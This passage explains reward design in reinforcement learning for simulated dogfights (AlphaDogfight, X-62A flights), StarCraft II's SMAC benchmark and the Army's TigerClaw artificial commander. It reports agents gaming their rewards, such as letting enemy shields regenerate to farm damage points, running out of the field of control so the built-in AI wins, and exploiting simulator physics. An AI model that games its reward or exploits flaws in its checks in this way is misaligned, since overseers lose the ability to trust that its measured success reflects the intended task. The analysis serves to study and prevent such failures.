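The simulator's own reward counted only the damage an aircraft dealt, so it was too sparse to learn from. A cone reaching 1° to each side of the nose covers about 1/13,000 of all possible directions, so an aircraft pointing at random would rarely deal damage even at the right distance. Pope and colleagues therefore added dense rewards based on angles, distances and altitude.

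Three separately trained policies could each fly the aircraft, sending 50 commands per second. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among them ten times per second, much as the Swiss commander policy chose between fighting and escaping.

The first of the three is the control zone policy, named after the region behind an opponent from which the opponent cannot dislodge a pursuer. At each step, the policy received about +1 if it was directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 if it was directly in front of the opponent, whichever way it was pointing. It also received rewards for closing in from behind and for hitting the opponent, and penalties for being hit, flying low and coming too close.

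For the other two policies, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, Lockheed replaced the reward for position with a penalty for pointing away from the opponent. The penalty was 0 when the aircraft's nose was on target and −1 when it pointed directly away. Because the penalty didn't depend on where the opponent's nose pointed, both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

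When the conservative shooter has its opponent on target at 2,000 feet and is not being hit itself, it receives a reward of 3 per step whether it attacks from the front or from behind. Under the same conditions, the control zone policy receives about 4 from behind but only 2 from the front, not counting the reward for closing in.

The conservative shooter's reward weights were 3 for hitting and −3 for being hit, regardless of distance. For the aggressive shooter, the weight for hitting rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, and the penalty for being hit grew similarly at close range. Pope and colleagues say the resulting policy took the most damaging shots at the risk of a counterattack and gave less weight to distant shots from its opponent.

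A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of a few fights, and the team revised the rewards until the behavior was satisfactory. The designers therefore chose each policy's style, including how much risk it took, through a few shaping terms. None of these terms was potential-based, so the best policy under them was not guaranteed to be the best under the contest's rules.

The selector's reward was closer to those rules: 5 for hitting, −5 for being hit, a penalty of up to 1 for pointing away and a penalty for flying low. The team trained the selector with the other three policies frozen. All four policies used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but the selector took fewer steps per second, so its future rewards were discounted less over the same period. A reward five seconds away kept 61% of its value for the selector and 8% for the policies flying the aircraft.

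Pope and colleagues also tried a selector that received only the rewards for hitting and being hit. In 300 simulated test fights, it won 150, lost 59 and drew 91. Two later selectors chose among the same three policies but also received the penalties for pointing away and flying low. One won 179 fights and lost 60, and the other won 184 and lost 58. The penalties seem to have turned draws into wins with little change in losses, although the later selectors also trained from a different mix of starting positions.

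### Why Lockheed's agent broke off its attacks

In the final, Lockheed's agent was usually shot down in the first head-on exchange, often leaving Falco with little health. Pope and colleagues observed that their agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and maneuver for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. They suspect the cause was a training shortcut in which the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooters more practice at hitting and being hit. With that much health, a single exchange rarely decided a fight. The agent also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could not detect when a little more damage would win.

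The published rewards suggest a more direct cause. The reward for hitting fades out around 1,000 feet, with only about 2% left at 800 feet, but the penalty for being hit stays at full strength down to roughly 400 feet. The table shows what each policy receives per step if two aircraft meet head-on and both are on target.

| Distance | Damage per second to each aircraft | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter | Control zone | Selector |
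|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 feet | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1,500 feet | 0.60 | +0.1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −3.9 | −4.9 |

These values treat being hit as a penalty, as Pope and colleagues describe it. The printed formula presumably contains a misprint, because its two minus signs cancel and would turn the penalty into a reward.

At 1,500 feet, trading hits one for one gives the selector and the conservative shooter no net reward, the aggressive shooter a small net reward, and the control zone policy a net penalty. At 800 feet, it gives all four a net penalty, so their rewards favor breaking off the attack. Under the contest's rules, the exchange is still even at that distance, and each hit does more damage than at 1,500 feet.

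The rewards also favored hits from too far away. The selector and the conservative shooter received the same reward per step on target at 2,500 feet as at 1,250 feet, where each step does 3.5 times the damage. Destroying an opponent from 2,500 feet therefore takes 3.5 times as long and, before discounting, earns 3.5 times the reward. In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits than Falco, but from a greater average distance and with less damage per hit.

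This behavior comes closer to reward exploitation than any other in the contest, because the agent could collect a high return while losing the fight. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody retrained the agent with a corrected reward. Bell instead attributes the result to Falco flying more smoothly and staying on target when Lockheed's agent did not. The 7% figure is evidence that this does not fully explain the result, although it may include hits from fights in which Lockheed's agent survived the first exchange.

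Another possible exploit, diving through the hard deck to end a fight while under constant fire, did not appear in testing. None of the published reward functions includes a reward for winning or a penalty for being shot down, so a quick enough dive could in theory improve the aircraft's return. The version Lockheed entered in the final lost 57 of its 300 test fights, all to gunfire.

### Sound tactics and simulator exploits

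Fighter pilots had told the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), whose team placed sixth, that the key to a dogfight is getting behind the opponent and staying there. According to GTRI (2020), Falco instead won by facing its opponents and shooting, which pilots seldom do. Air Force training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and limit gunshot angles to 135°, which excludes head-on attacks. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft in the fights against Banger routinely broke these limits.

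The head-on shot was a sound tactic. The contest had no rule against it, and the angle limit applies in training but not in combat. Banger said that training habits had made such shots uncomfortable, and that an autonomous aircraft that took them would be welcome in a real fight.

A commander might not want this tactic. The contest weighted losses and kills equally, so any exchange with a better than even chance of winning was worth taking. Falco's 16 kills for 4 losses would be a poor result for a commander who valued each of their own aircraft at more than four of the enemy's. Pope and colleagues recommend their own agent, which lost the final, for situations where self-preservation matters most, and their argument is reasonable.

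Falco's extremely close flying is harder to defend. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco sometimes turned away less than 100 feet before a collision. The 500-foot rule also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. Under the scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe, only gunfire and low altitude could destroy an aircraft, so debris was not a danger. The simulated gun did no damage inside 500 feet, but an aircraft could keep shooting until it reached that distance without risking a debris strike. To that extent, the close passes exploited the simulator.

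Falco's aim also depended on the simulation. The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without sensor noise. An angle of 1° spans about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet and about 17 feet at 1,000 feet, so an error of that size in the opponent's estimated position could turn a hit into a miss. Banger's headset displayed information intended to match what the agent received, but a human cannot turn exact coordinates into ten control commands per second. The simulation also had no bullets, so the shooter did not have to aim ahead of a moving target.

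DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic characteristics. Accuracy that helps only under such conditions counts as a simulator exploit, although the agents did not discover a hidden fault, since the organizers had simplified the task on purpose. Some of Falco's skill at controlling the aircraft might remain useful with real sensors.

Javorsek also said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and that some of its behavior was peculiar. He did not identify an artifact in these remarks, so the exploit is only suspected.

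Some odd behavior was bad flying rather than an exploit. Bell said that in earlier rounds, Heron's agents had flown through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, which lost them fights and gained them nothing. Banger tried to take advantage of this weakness in the fifth fight by descending to the minimum altitude, but Heron had already removed it through training.

### Learned agents in a real F-16

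The ACE program moved from simulation to flight in December 2022, using the X-62A (VISTA), a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Agents from ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) program made 12 test flights that month, according to AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). They fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then ACE's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, as quoted in The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023).

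In September 2023, an agent in the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had learned from rewards in billions of simulated runs. They had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent trained that way could exploit the simulator in another way, by winning with turns that would break a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before the live dogfights, in which the agent first flew only defensively and then gradually took on more attacking roles. Officials kept the results of the dogfights secret.

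This time DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) recounts that the team wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes changed the flight software within a day. The X-62A also has its own safety system, which let engineers fly revised agents within hours. Pilots on board could take over, but Hefron said they never had to during the 21 flights before the dogfights.

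It is unclear how much of the agents' good behavior came from their rewards and how much from limits outside the network. The difference matters because a larger reward can outweigh a penalty. If an agent loses 2 points for flying within 500 feet of another aircraft and gains 5 for a kill, it may learn to break the rule whenever a kill is likely. An outside limit changes a command that would break the rule before the aircraft carries it out, regardless of the expected reward.

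Researchers have tested such limits on the X-62A and on a simulation of it. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft while a separate filter altered the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that flew on the real aircraft in September 2024. It blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller and passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human pilot flew the aircraft, these flights did not test the filter on a learned policy. A filter of this kind can keep aircraft apart, but it does not settle whether a policy should risk its aircraft for a kill.

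Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, pointed out in 2024 that there was no way to flight-certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, and that such a system's reasoning can be opaque.

### Flights in 2026 and the step to several aircraft

The dogfights of 2023 still left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the missing elements. In April 2026, agents in the Air Force's X-62A used a real infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). An agent that relies on such a sensor lacks the perfect information that helped Falco, although intercepting a target is simpler than dogfighting.

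The Air Force has also converted a group of ordinary F-16s into test aircraft under its VENOM program. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit can flip a switch to return to human control. DARPA does not explain how the agent learned to fly, so the announcement is not clear evidence of a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

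Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters had become routine by September and that the next step was combat beyond visual range. A follow-on DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is to use the VENOM aircraft for this longer-range combat. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports a plan to move from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months.

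The X-62A dogfights of 2023 involved one agent against one human pilot, and Hefron described dogfights with a human and an AI pilot on the same side as a future goal. In November 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software controlled several Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to accompany crewed fighters, as they flew together. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jets flew in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range.

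Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, so Hivemind and Falco now belong to the same company. Autonomy software can combine learned policies with planners and hand-written rules, so the shared ownership does not show that the jets learned their formation tactics from rewards.

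## StarCraft units that let enemy shields recover

It remains uncertain whether Lockheed's rewards caused it to lose the AlphaDogfight final. The evidence is clearer in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game about armies of futuristic soldiers and machines, where researchers saw rewards rise while victories fell over the same training run. US Army researchers have also used the game to train an artificial commander.

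*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark built from small battles in the game. Each unit on the learning side is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings and can shoot only at nearby enemies. The game's built-in script controls the opposing army. The 14 scenarios range from even fights with five units on each side to six soldiers facing 24 fast attackers. SMAC became a popular test for multi-agent reinforcement learning. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a harder successor, describes the best algorithms' results on the original as near-perfect.

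### What SMAC rewards

The stated goal in SMAC is to win as many battles as possible. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learning side.

By default, the whole team receives a dense reward during training, with one point for each point of damage it deals, 10 for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning. SMAC scales these rewards so that the highest possible return is about 20. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a simplified version of the benchmark, the scaling divides each reward by the sum of all enemy health, shields and bonuses, then multiplies by 20. The return can still exceed 20 because some units recover health or shields during the battle.

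SMAC also offers a sparse reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, much closer to the stated goal. But Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most scenarios. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use the default reward everywhere so that results are comparable. Any weakness in that reward therefore affects much of the research on SMAC.

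One weakness involves the Protoss, one of the game's three races, whose units have shields that absorb damage before the units lose health. A shield grows back if its owner takes no damage for a while. In an account for Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan recalls that the trained agents passed up chances to kill Protoss enemies and let their shields recover. The agents then repeatedly shot the shields down and let them grow back, collecting the damage reward each time.

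Zawalski and colleagues saw the same behavior in the released benchmark. In their scenario, three Protoss Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five Protoss Zealots, which are stronger at close quarters. The Stalkers have to shoot, retreat and shoot again. After brief training, they won almost every battle. Later, their return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The median win rate over ten training runs was 0%, compared with 98% to 100% for three other algorithms in the same scenario.

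A copy of the policy from earlier in training would therefore have been better at the actual task. The other algorithms' results show that the default reward does not always lead to the cycle. Zawalski and colleagues trained for three days or until the results stopped changing, and it is unclear whether the other algorithms would have learned the cycle with more training.

### One battle in numbers

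A simplified version of this battle shows when the cycle earns more than winning. Suppose each of the five enemy Zealots has 100 health points and 50 shield points, for a total of 750. The rewards for five kills and the victory bonus bring the total to 1,000, so SMAC multiplies every point by 0.02, and a victory without the cycle earns 20.

Suppose also that the time limit is 250 steps. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers need to keep shooting and retreating for at least 100 steps. Suppose that after 100 steps all five Zealots have no shields and are almost dead. Killing them now earns 50 points for the kills and 200 for the victory, or 5 after scaling. If the Stalkers hold back, the Zealots' shields recover by, say, a combined average of 4 points per step. Shooting these points away again earns 0.08 per step after scaling.

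| Plan from step 100 | Sum of rewards | Discounted return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill all five at once | 5 | 5 | Win |
| Repeat the cycle until time runs out | 12 | 6.2 | Defeat |
| Repeat the cycle, then kill all five at the last moment | 17 | 7.3 | Win |

The third column uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, as both studies do. Letting time run out and losing still earns more than winning immediately. Each step of waiting earns 0.08 and reduces the value of the final reward of 5 by only 1%, or 0.05. The cycle would no longer increase the return if the enemies recovered fewer than 2.5 points per step.

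A lower discount factor would make waiting less attractive. At 0.98, each step of delay would lose 0.10 in reward, more than it gains. But the victory bonus of 4 would also count for less at the start of the battle. If victory is 100 steps away, the bonus is worth about 1.5 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.5 with 0.98.

The best plan in the table still ends in a win, but the agents trained by Zawalski and colleagues usually lost. These agents may have been unable to time a last-minute attack, because the observations that Samvelyan and colleagues list don't include a clock, and the standard networks that Zawalski and colleagues used had no memory to count steps with.

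With these numbers, the cycle yields a net gain only if at least three Zealots are alive. A single Zealot that recovers 0.8 points per step adds only 0.016 per step to the reward, while delaying its death subtracts 0.042. The example also assumes that the Stalkers can stay out of the Zealots' reach for the rest of the battle and shoot at shields without accidentally killing a Zealot.

The cycle earns more reward under the released code than the published description suggests. *UneVEn* (2020), which tests a learning algorithm on SMAC, explains the calculation. The code adds the change in the enemies' health and shields to the bonuses for kills, then takes the absolute value, so a negative total becomes positive. If the enemies recover 4 points in a step and take no damage, the team receives 4 points, the same as for dealing 4 points of damage.

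In the example, the Stalkers would then earn rewards both while the enemy shields recovered and while shooting them down. If recovery and damage happened in different steps, the second plan would have a discounted return of about 12.5 instead of 6.2. The cycle would be worthwhile with only two Zealots alive.

### Repairing the reward

Dharna and colleagues mention that the SMAC team patched the shield exploit, but they don't explain how. Zawalski and colleagues still found the cycle in 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an index of activity on the project's code, lists a report titled "Bug in Reward function" and a proposed change titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Both were still open more than three years after they were submitted.

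The simplest fix is to reduce the reward when enemies recover. SMAC has a non-default setting that does this. In the example, a recovery of 4 shield points would then reduce the reward by 0.08. Shooting the shields down again one step later would add 0.08, which discounting reduces to 0.0792, so each cycle would result in a small net loss of reward.

*UneVEn* tests two common algorithms with the default reward and with this setting. On most maps, each algorithm performed similarly under both rewards, and on some maps performance improved when recovery reduced the reward. The paper suggests that the absolute value in the default reward had interfered with learning by rewarding agents for letting enemies heal. This is a hypothesis, because the comparison measured performance, not how often agents repeated the cycle.

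Potential-based shaping would also have removed the incentive. If the potential Φ is −0.02 times the enemies' remaining health and shield points, it is close to 0 when the five Zealots have almost no points left. A recovery of 4 points lowers Φ to −0.08, which gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−0.08) = −0.0792. Removing those points in the next step gives 0.08, which is discounted to 0.0792 and exactly cancels the loss. If Φ is set to zero when the battle ends, including when time runs out, repeating this cycle until the end earns essentially nothing, compared with 5 for killing the Zealots.

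Potential-based shaping works here because the damage reward was meant only to help the agents learn to win. It could still have guided them toward damaging enemies, but they would no longer have earned a higher return by repeatedly letting shields recover and damaging them again.

### Leaving the field of control

Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's creators, described to Dharna and colleagues another failure that reward shaping could not have prevented. In the first experiments without shaping, rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behavior, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the learned policies could command them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle quite competently.

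Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the repair of the shield exploit, but Foerster's account dates it to the first experiments. Either way, the agents earned rewards for winning, and handing over control was an easier way to win than learning to fight together. Under the earlier definitions, this was a simulator exploit because it depended on a gap between the training software and the game.

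Suppose the agents would win 40% of battles by fighting and 60% by handing control to the built-in AI. With a reward of 1 for each win and no discounting, the two policies have expected returns of 0.4 and 0.6. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to both, so handing over control remains the better policy. A potential based on enemy health would not favor fighting during the battle either, since it rises whenever enemies take damage, regardless of who commands the units that cause it.

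The SMAC team changed the software so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene when units crossed the boundary. A large enough penalty for leaving would also have discouraged the behavior.

StarCraft's built-in AI normally makes units return fire without an order. In the published benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues also turned this response off for the learning side, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. They don't say whether the earlier exploit prompted this change.

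The shield exploit was easier to detect than the second failure because a graph of the return and the win rate showed them diverging. In the second case, the units were winning, so a high win rate would have looked like success. The researchers noticed the problem only when they examined what the units did.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments produced similar simulator exploits. In a simulated space with movable boxes, walls and ramps, a team of hiders earned rewards for staying hidden and a team of seekers for finding them. Dharna and colleagues recount that the first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

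The agents then exploited faults in the simulated physics. Seekers could climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders learned to force ramps through the outer walls, out of the seekers' reach. As in SMAC's second failure, the reward was sound.

### Losses that cost nothing

SMAC's default reward does not penalize a team for losing its own units. The formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes only damage to enemies, kills and victory. A team that wins with one survivor can therefore earn the same 20 points as one that loses no units. Agents still have some reason to stay alive, because dead units cannot deal damage or help win.

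Researchers can turn on a penalty for damage to friendly units and for their deaths. According to *UneVEn*, the penalty counts these losses at half the value of enemy losses by default. The death of a friendly unit then subtracts 5 points, in addition to the penalty for the damage it took, while killing an enemy adds 10. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses these values for deaths and calls its dense reward conventional. Two papers can therefore both refer to the standard SMAC reward when only one of them penalizes losses.

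*StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) had already used a reward that penalized losses, subtracting damage to the team's own units from damage to the enemy. The reward also adjusted for the size of the armies, so that the penalty for losing the whole team equaled the reward for destroying the whole opposing army.

The missing penalty matters most in a scenario called "corridor", where the agents control six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, which are weaker but fast. The map has a narrow passage, and Samvelyan and colleagues expected the Zealots to block it together so that only a few enemies could attack at once. The agents trained by Zawalski and colleagues instead used one or two Zealots to draw most of the Zerglings to the other side of the map, where those Zealots died. The rest hid in a corner, defeated the few enemies that came their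 way, and then attacked the main group from behind. The policy won 91% of its battles.

Zawalski and colleagues list sacrificing a unit to deceive the opponent as a technique that professional players use. It is a legitimate tactic in a game where only victory matters. The shared reward also gives the decoys no reason to avoid it, because the victory bonus counts fully toward their return even if they die early.

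A penalty for losses might not have changed the behavior. If each Zealot has 150 health and shield points, the optional penalty at half weight subtracts 75 points for the damage and 5 for the death. Losing two decoys would subtract 160 points, while losing all six Zealots in an open fight would subtract 480 and forfeit the victory bonus of 200. Sacrificing the decoys is clearly better than that defeat, but it might be worse than blocking the passage if blocking wins as often and loses fewer units.

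The published results don't show whether the decoys are a considered tactic or a result of the missing penalty. One algorithm in the comparison by Zawalski and colleagues won 100% of its battles in the corridor, but the table reports only win rates, not how many Zealots the algorithm lost. To find out, researchers could train the same agents with several penalties for lost units and count survivors as well as victories.

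*UneVEn* warns that such penalties, when they give friendly and enemy losses equal weight, make agents more likely to avoid an action that would succeed if they all took it together, because they are penalized when only one or two of them try it. The paper still used penalties for losses in training, citing earlier evidence that they improved performance. The penalties served as a training aid, and nobody had to decide how many units a victory was worth.

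The decoy tactic also depends on the opponent. After killing the decoys, the Zerglings moved to the far side of the map and waited instead of searching for the remaining Zealots. A human opponent might have gone looking for them. *SMACv2* showed that in many of the original SMAC scenarios, a policy that observed only the number of the current time step could win a substantial share of battles. High win rates in SMAC are therefore weak evidence that agents can adapt a sacrifice to a new situation or recognize when it would be pointless.

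## The US Army's TigerClaw artificial commander

In SMAC's small battles, every unit was a separate agent, and the default reward ignored friendly losses. US Army researchers used the same game for a larger battle, in which one learned agent directs a whole attacking force and loses points for every friendly unit destroyed. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) at the Army Research Laboratory call this agent an "artificial commander" in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*. They hope such agents will eventually help human commanders and their staffs plan faster.

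The team preferred a learned policy to a planner because earlier military planning tools, some of them optimizers, needed a precise description of the problem, and adding a new weapon or tactic took long and expensive manual work. An agent that learned from simulated battles might avoid most of that work, although somebody still had to write its reward.

The TigerClaw scenario came from military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. According to *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021), the mission requires an armored task force to cross a dry riverbed, the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy the enemy and seize an objective called Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east.

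The researchers rebuilt the terrain in StarCraft II's map editor and made the riverbed impassable except at a few crossing points. They adapted the game's futuristic units to resemble tanks, infantry, mortars and aircraft. They took weapon ranges from public sources and speeds from the operation order. They estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and absorb, choosing values that gave both sides a challenge. The casualty figures below therefore depend partly on those estimates. Friendly units fought only when the agent ordered them to, so the game's built-in AI could not win the battle for them, as it had in the early SMAC experiments.

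### A mission order in four numbers

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Friendly force crosses the riverbed | +10 |
| Friendly force retreats back across it | −10 |
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 |
| Friendly unit destroyed | −10 |

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues trained agents on the same scenario. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), specifies that each unit, a platoon, earns the crossing reward separately, so getting one platoon across is worth as much as destroying one enemy platoon.

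None of the four reward values relates to Lion. Goecks and colleagues write that the game score encodes control of certain locations, but the only location they list a reward for is the far side of the riverbed. A force that crosses the riverbed and destroys the enemy therefore earns the same whether it seizes Lion or stops short of it.

The reward also has no deadline, although the way must be clear when the main attack arrives. It gives the same weight to a scout platoon as to a tank platoon, on both sides. According to *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022), the enemy occupies a neutral city, but the reward includes no penalty for damaging the city.

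Military orders usually include the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve. Goecks and colleagues suggest turning this intent into further reward terms. Narayanan and colleagues planned rewards for keeping units together as teams and attacking the intended objective as teams. They wanted the resulting behavior to seem reasonable to a military expert. However, each new term would need a number, so somebody would have to decide how many platoons seizing Lion was worth.

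In a small simulated experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School, changing such a number changed the agents' behavior. Cannon and Goericke (2021), in *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to command two units against one stationary enemy unit and varied the reward per turn for occupying a city. When the reward was zero, the agents destroyed the enemy and ignored the city. At 60 points per turn, they bypassed the enemy and occupied the city.

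At 20 points, the best plan was to destroy the enemy and also occupy the city. Three of the five agents learned this plan and earned a return of about 240. The other two settled early in training on going straight to the city, which earned 180, and never found the better plan.

On a second map, where the friendly force starts out defending Fort Irwin in California, Dabholkar and colleagues removed the crossing reward to encourage the agent to defend. The trained agent aggressively pursued the enemy instead. The remaining rewards counted destroyed units wherever they were on the map, so the agent had no incentive to stay near the fort. Destroying the attackers also protects the fort, but a commander who needed the force to hold its position would have to include that in the reward.

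### Crossing the riverbed repeatedly

The crossing reward resembles the progress reward that led the simulated cyclist to ride in circles. An agent might try to collect the crossing reward repeatedly by sending a platoon back and forth.

Suppose a platoon crosses, turns back after k steps, crosses again after another k steps, and continues forever. Its discounted return is

10 − 10γᵏ + 10γ²ᵏ − … = 10 / (1 + γᵏ)

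Goecks and colleagues don't give their discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the return from shuttling is about 5.25, compared with 10 for crossing once and staying. Shuttling earns between 5 and 10 for any k, so staying is always better.

The retreat penalty closes the loophole. Without it, the shuttling platoon would earn 10 / (1 − γ²ᵏ), or about 54.9. Narayanan and colleagues describe the penalty in their text but omit it from their table of rewards, so a researcher who copied only the table would leave the loophole open.

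For a platoon that survives, the crossing reward and retreat penalty together have the same discounted value as a reward of 0.1 for every step on the far side. A shuttling platoon spends half its time there, so it earns roughly half as much as one that stays across.

A platoon that dies on the far side, however, keeps its full crossing reward. If it dies 20 steps after crossing, it contributes 10 − 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 1.8, even if it achieved nothing there. A platoon that stays behind contributes 0, so the pointless loss, considered on its own, earns more than staying out of the battle. Without discounting, the two would be equal. With discounting, if designers also took back the crossing reward when a platoon died, its contribution would fall to about −6.4.

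The published results don't show whether agents sacrificed platoons for this reason, but Goecks and colleagues warn that learned policies will sacrifice units if doing so leads to a higher reward, which a human commander might not accept. They included the penalty for losses to address this, but found it hard to balance against the other goals.

### Results in StarCraft II

The first agent trained in 8,000 simulated battles against a scripted opponent. Goecks and colleagues then tested it in 100 battles and compared it with a human player who fought ten. The agent earned slightly more reward than the human and lost fewer units. In the introduction, the researchers write that the trained algorithms can significantly outperform human and doctrine-based baselines, but in the results section they describe the StarCraft II agent's performance as comparable to the human's and only slightly better.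 Ten battles by one player are a weak baseline. The agent had also trained on the reward used to measure success, and the comparison did not include whether either side seized Lion.

In 2022, Waytowich and colleagues kept the reward but changed the training. They recorded a human playing the scenario and had the agent take over near the end of the recording. Each time the agent scored about as well as the human from that point, they moved its starting point further back, until it could play the whole battle.

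The team trained one version of this agent with an image of the battlefield that included the terrain, and another without it. For comparison, it trained two agents that always started at the beginning. The last column of the table shows the net reward for the average losses, with 10 added per enemy unit and 10 subtracted per friendly unit, excluding the crossing reward.

| Who directed the force | Friendly units lost | Enemy units destroyed | Points from losses and kills |
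|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Agent trained from the demonstration, with terrain | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Agent trained from the demonstration, without terrain | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| Agent trained from the beginning, with terrain | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
| Agent trained from the beginning, without terrain | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |

Waytowich and colleagues' best agent matched the human expert in friendly losses but destroyed almost four fewer enemy units, although they conclude that it matched the expert. Among the agents that could see the terrain, learning from the demonstration led to lower enemy losses than ordinary training, although they write that it led to higher ones.

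The difference in friendly losses is more informative. Two agents trained with the same four reward values, but one lost about 3 units per battle and the other almost 14. The demonstration had guided the first toward a better way of fighting, which the second did not find in about 112,000 simulated battles. As with the Swiss commander policies, the reward alone did not determine how the agents fought.

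The best agent's tanks also traveled almost four times as far as the human's, and its aircraft more than three times as far. Waytowich and colleagues note that this could mean higher fuel use, which the reward did not penalize. The agent's aircraft finished with 29% of their health on average, compared with 60% in the human demonstration, while its other units finished slightly healthier than the human's. Because only destroyed units reduced the reward, damage that did not destroy an aircraft had no direct penalty.

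In early experiments, an agent had also exploited a simulator flaw that let armored units cross supposedly impassable terrain. The scenario is built around a riverbed with few crossing points, so a force that can cross anywhere avoids much of the tactical problem. Goecks and colleagues say that researchers often discover such exploits only when they examine a policy's behavior after training.

Dabholkar and colleagues later found that small, deliberate changes to what the agents observed sharply reduced their reward in most tests. The best-trained agents were more vulnerable than a partly trained one, so a high score under normal conditions does not guarantee reliability when an enemy can tamper with the data.

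### The same attack in a military simulator

Goecks and colleagues also rebuilt TigerClaw in OpSim, a simulator that the US Army can use to compare plans and rehearse missions. Here the reward was different:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy unit damaged | +0.5 |
| Enemy unit destroyed | +1 |
| Friendly unit damaged | −0.5 |
| Friendly unit destroyed | −1 |
| Each step, per kilometer from the goal | −0.01 |

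The last term gives the agent a reason to reach its destination quickly, which the StarCraft II reward lacked. Before discounting, spending ten steps 10 km from the goal lowers the reward as much as losing a friendly unit. The paper doesn't specify whether the distance penalty stops when a unit is destroyed. If it does, losing a unit early could raise the total reward.

After 212,000 simulated battles, the trained agent lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 for the baseline, a set of rules that military experts had written from doctrine. The agent evidently did not learn to lose units early. Enemy losses rose from 5.4 under the rules to 8.4 under the agent. The agent sent only tank and infantry companies, equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, into the fight and kept more vulnerable units away from the enemy.

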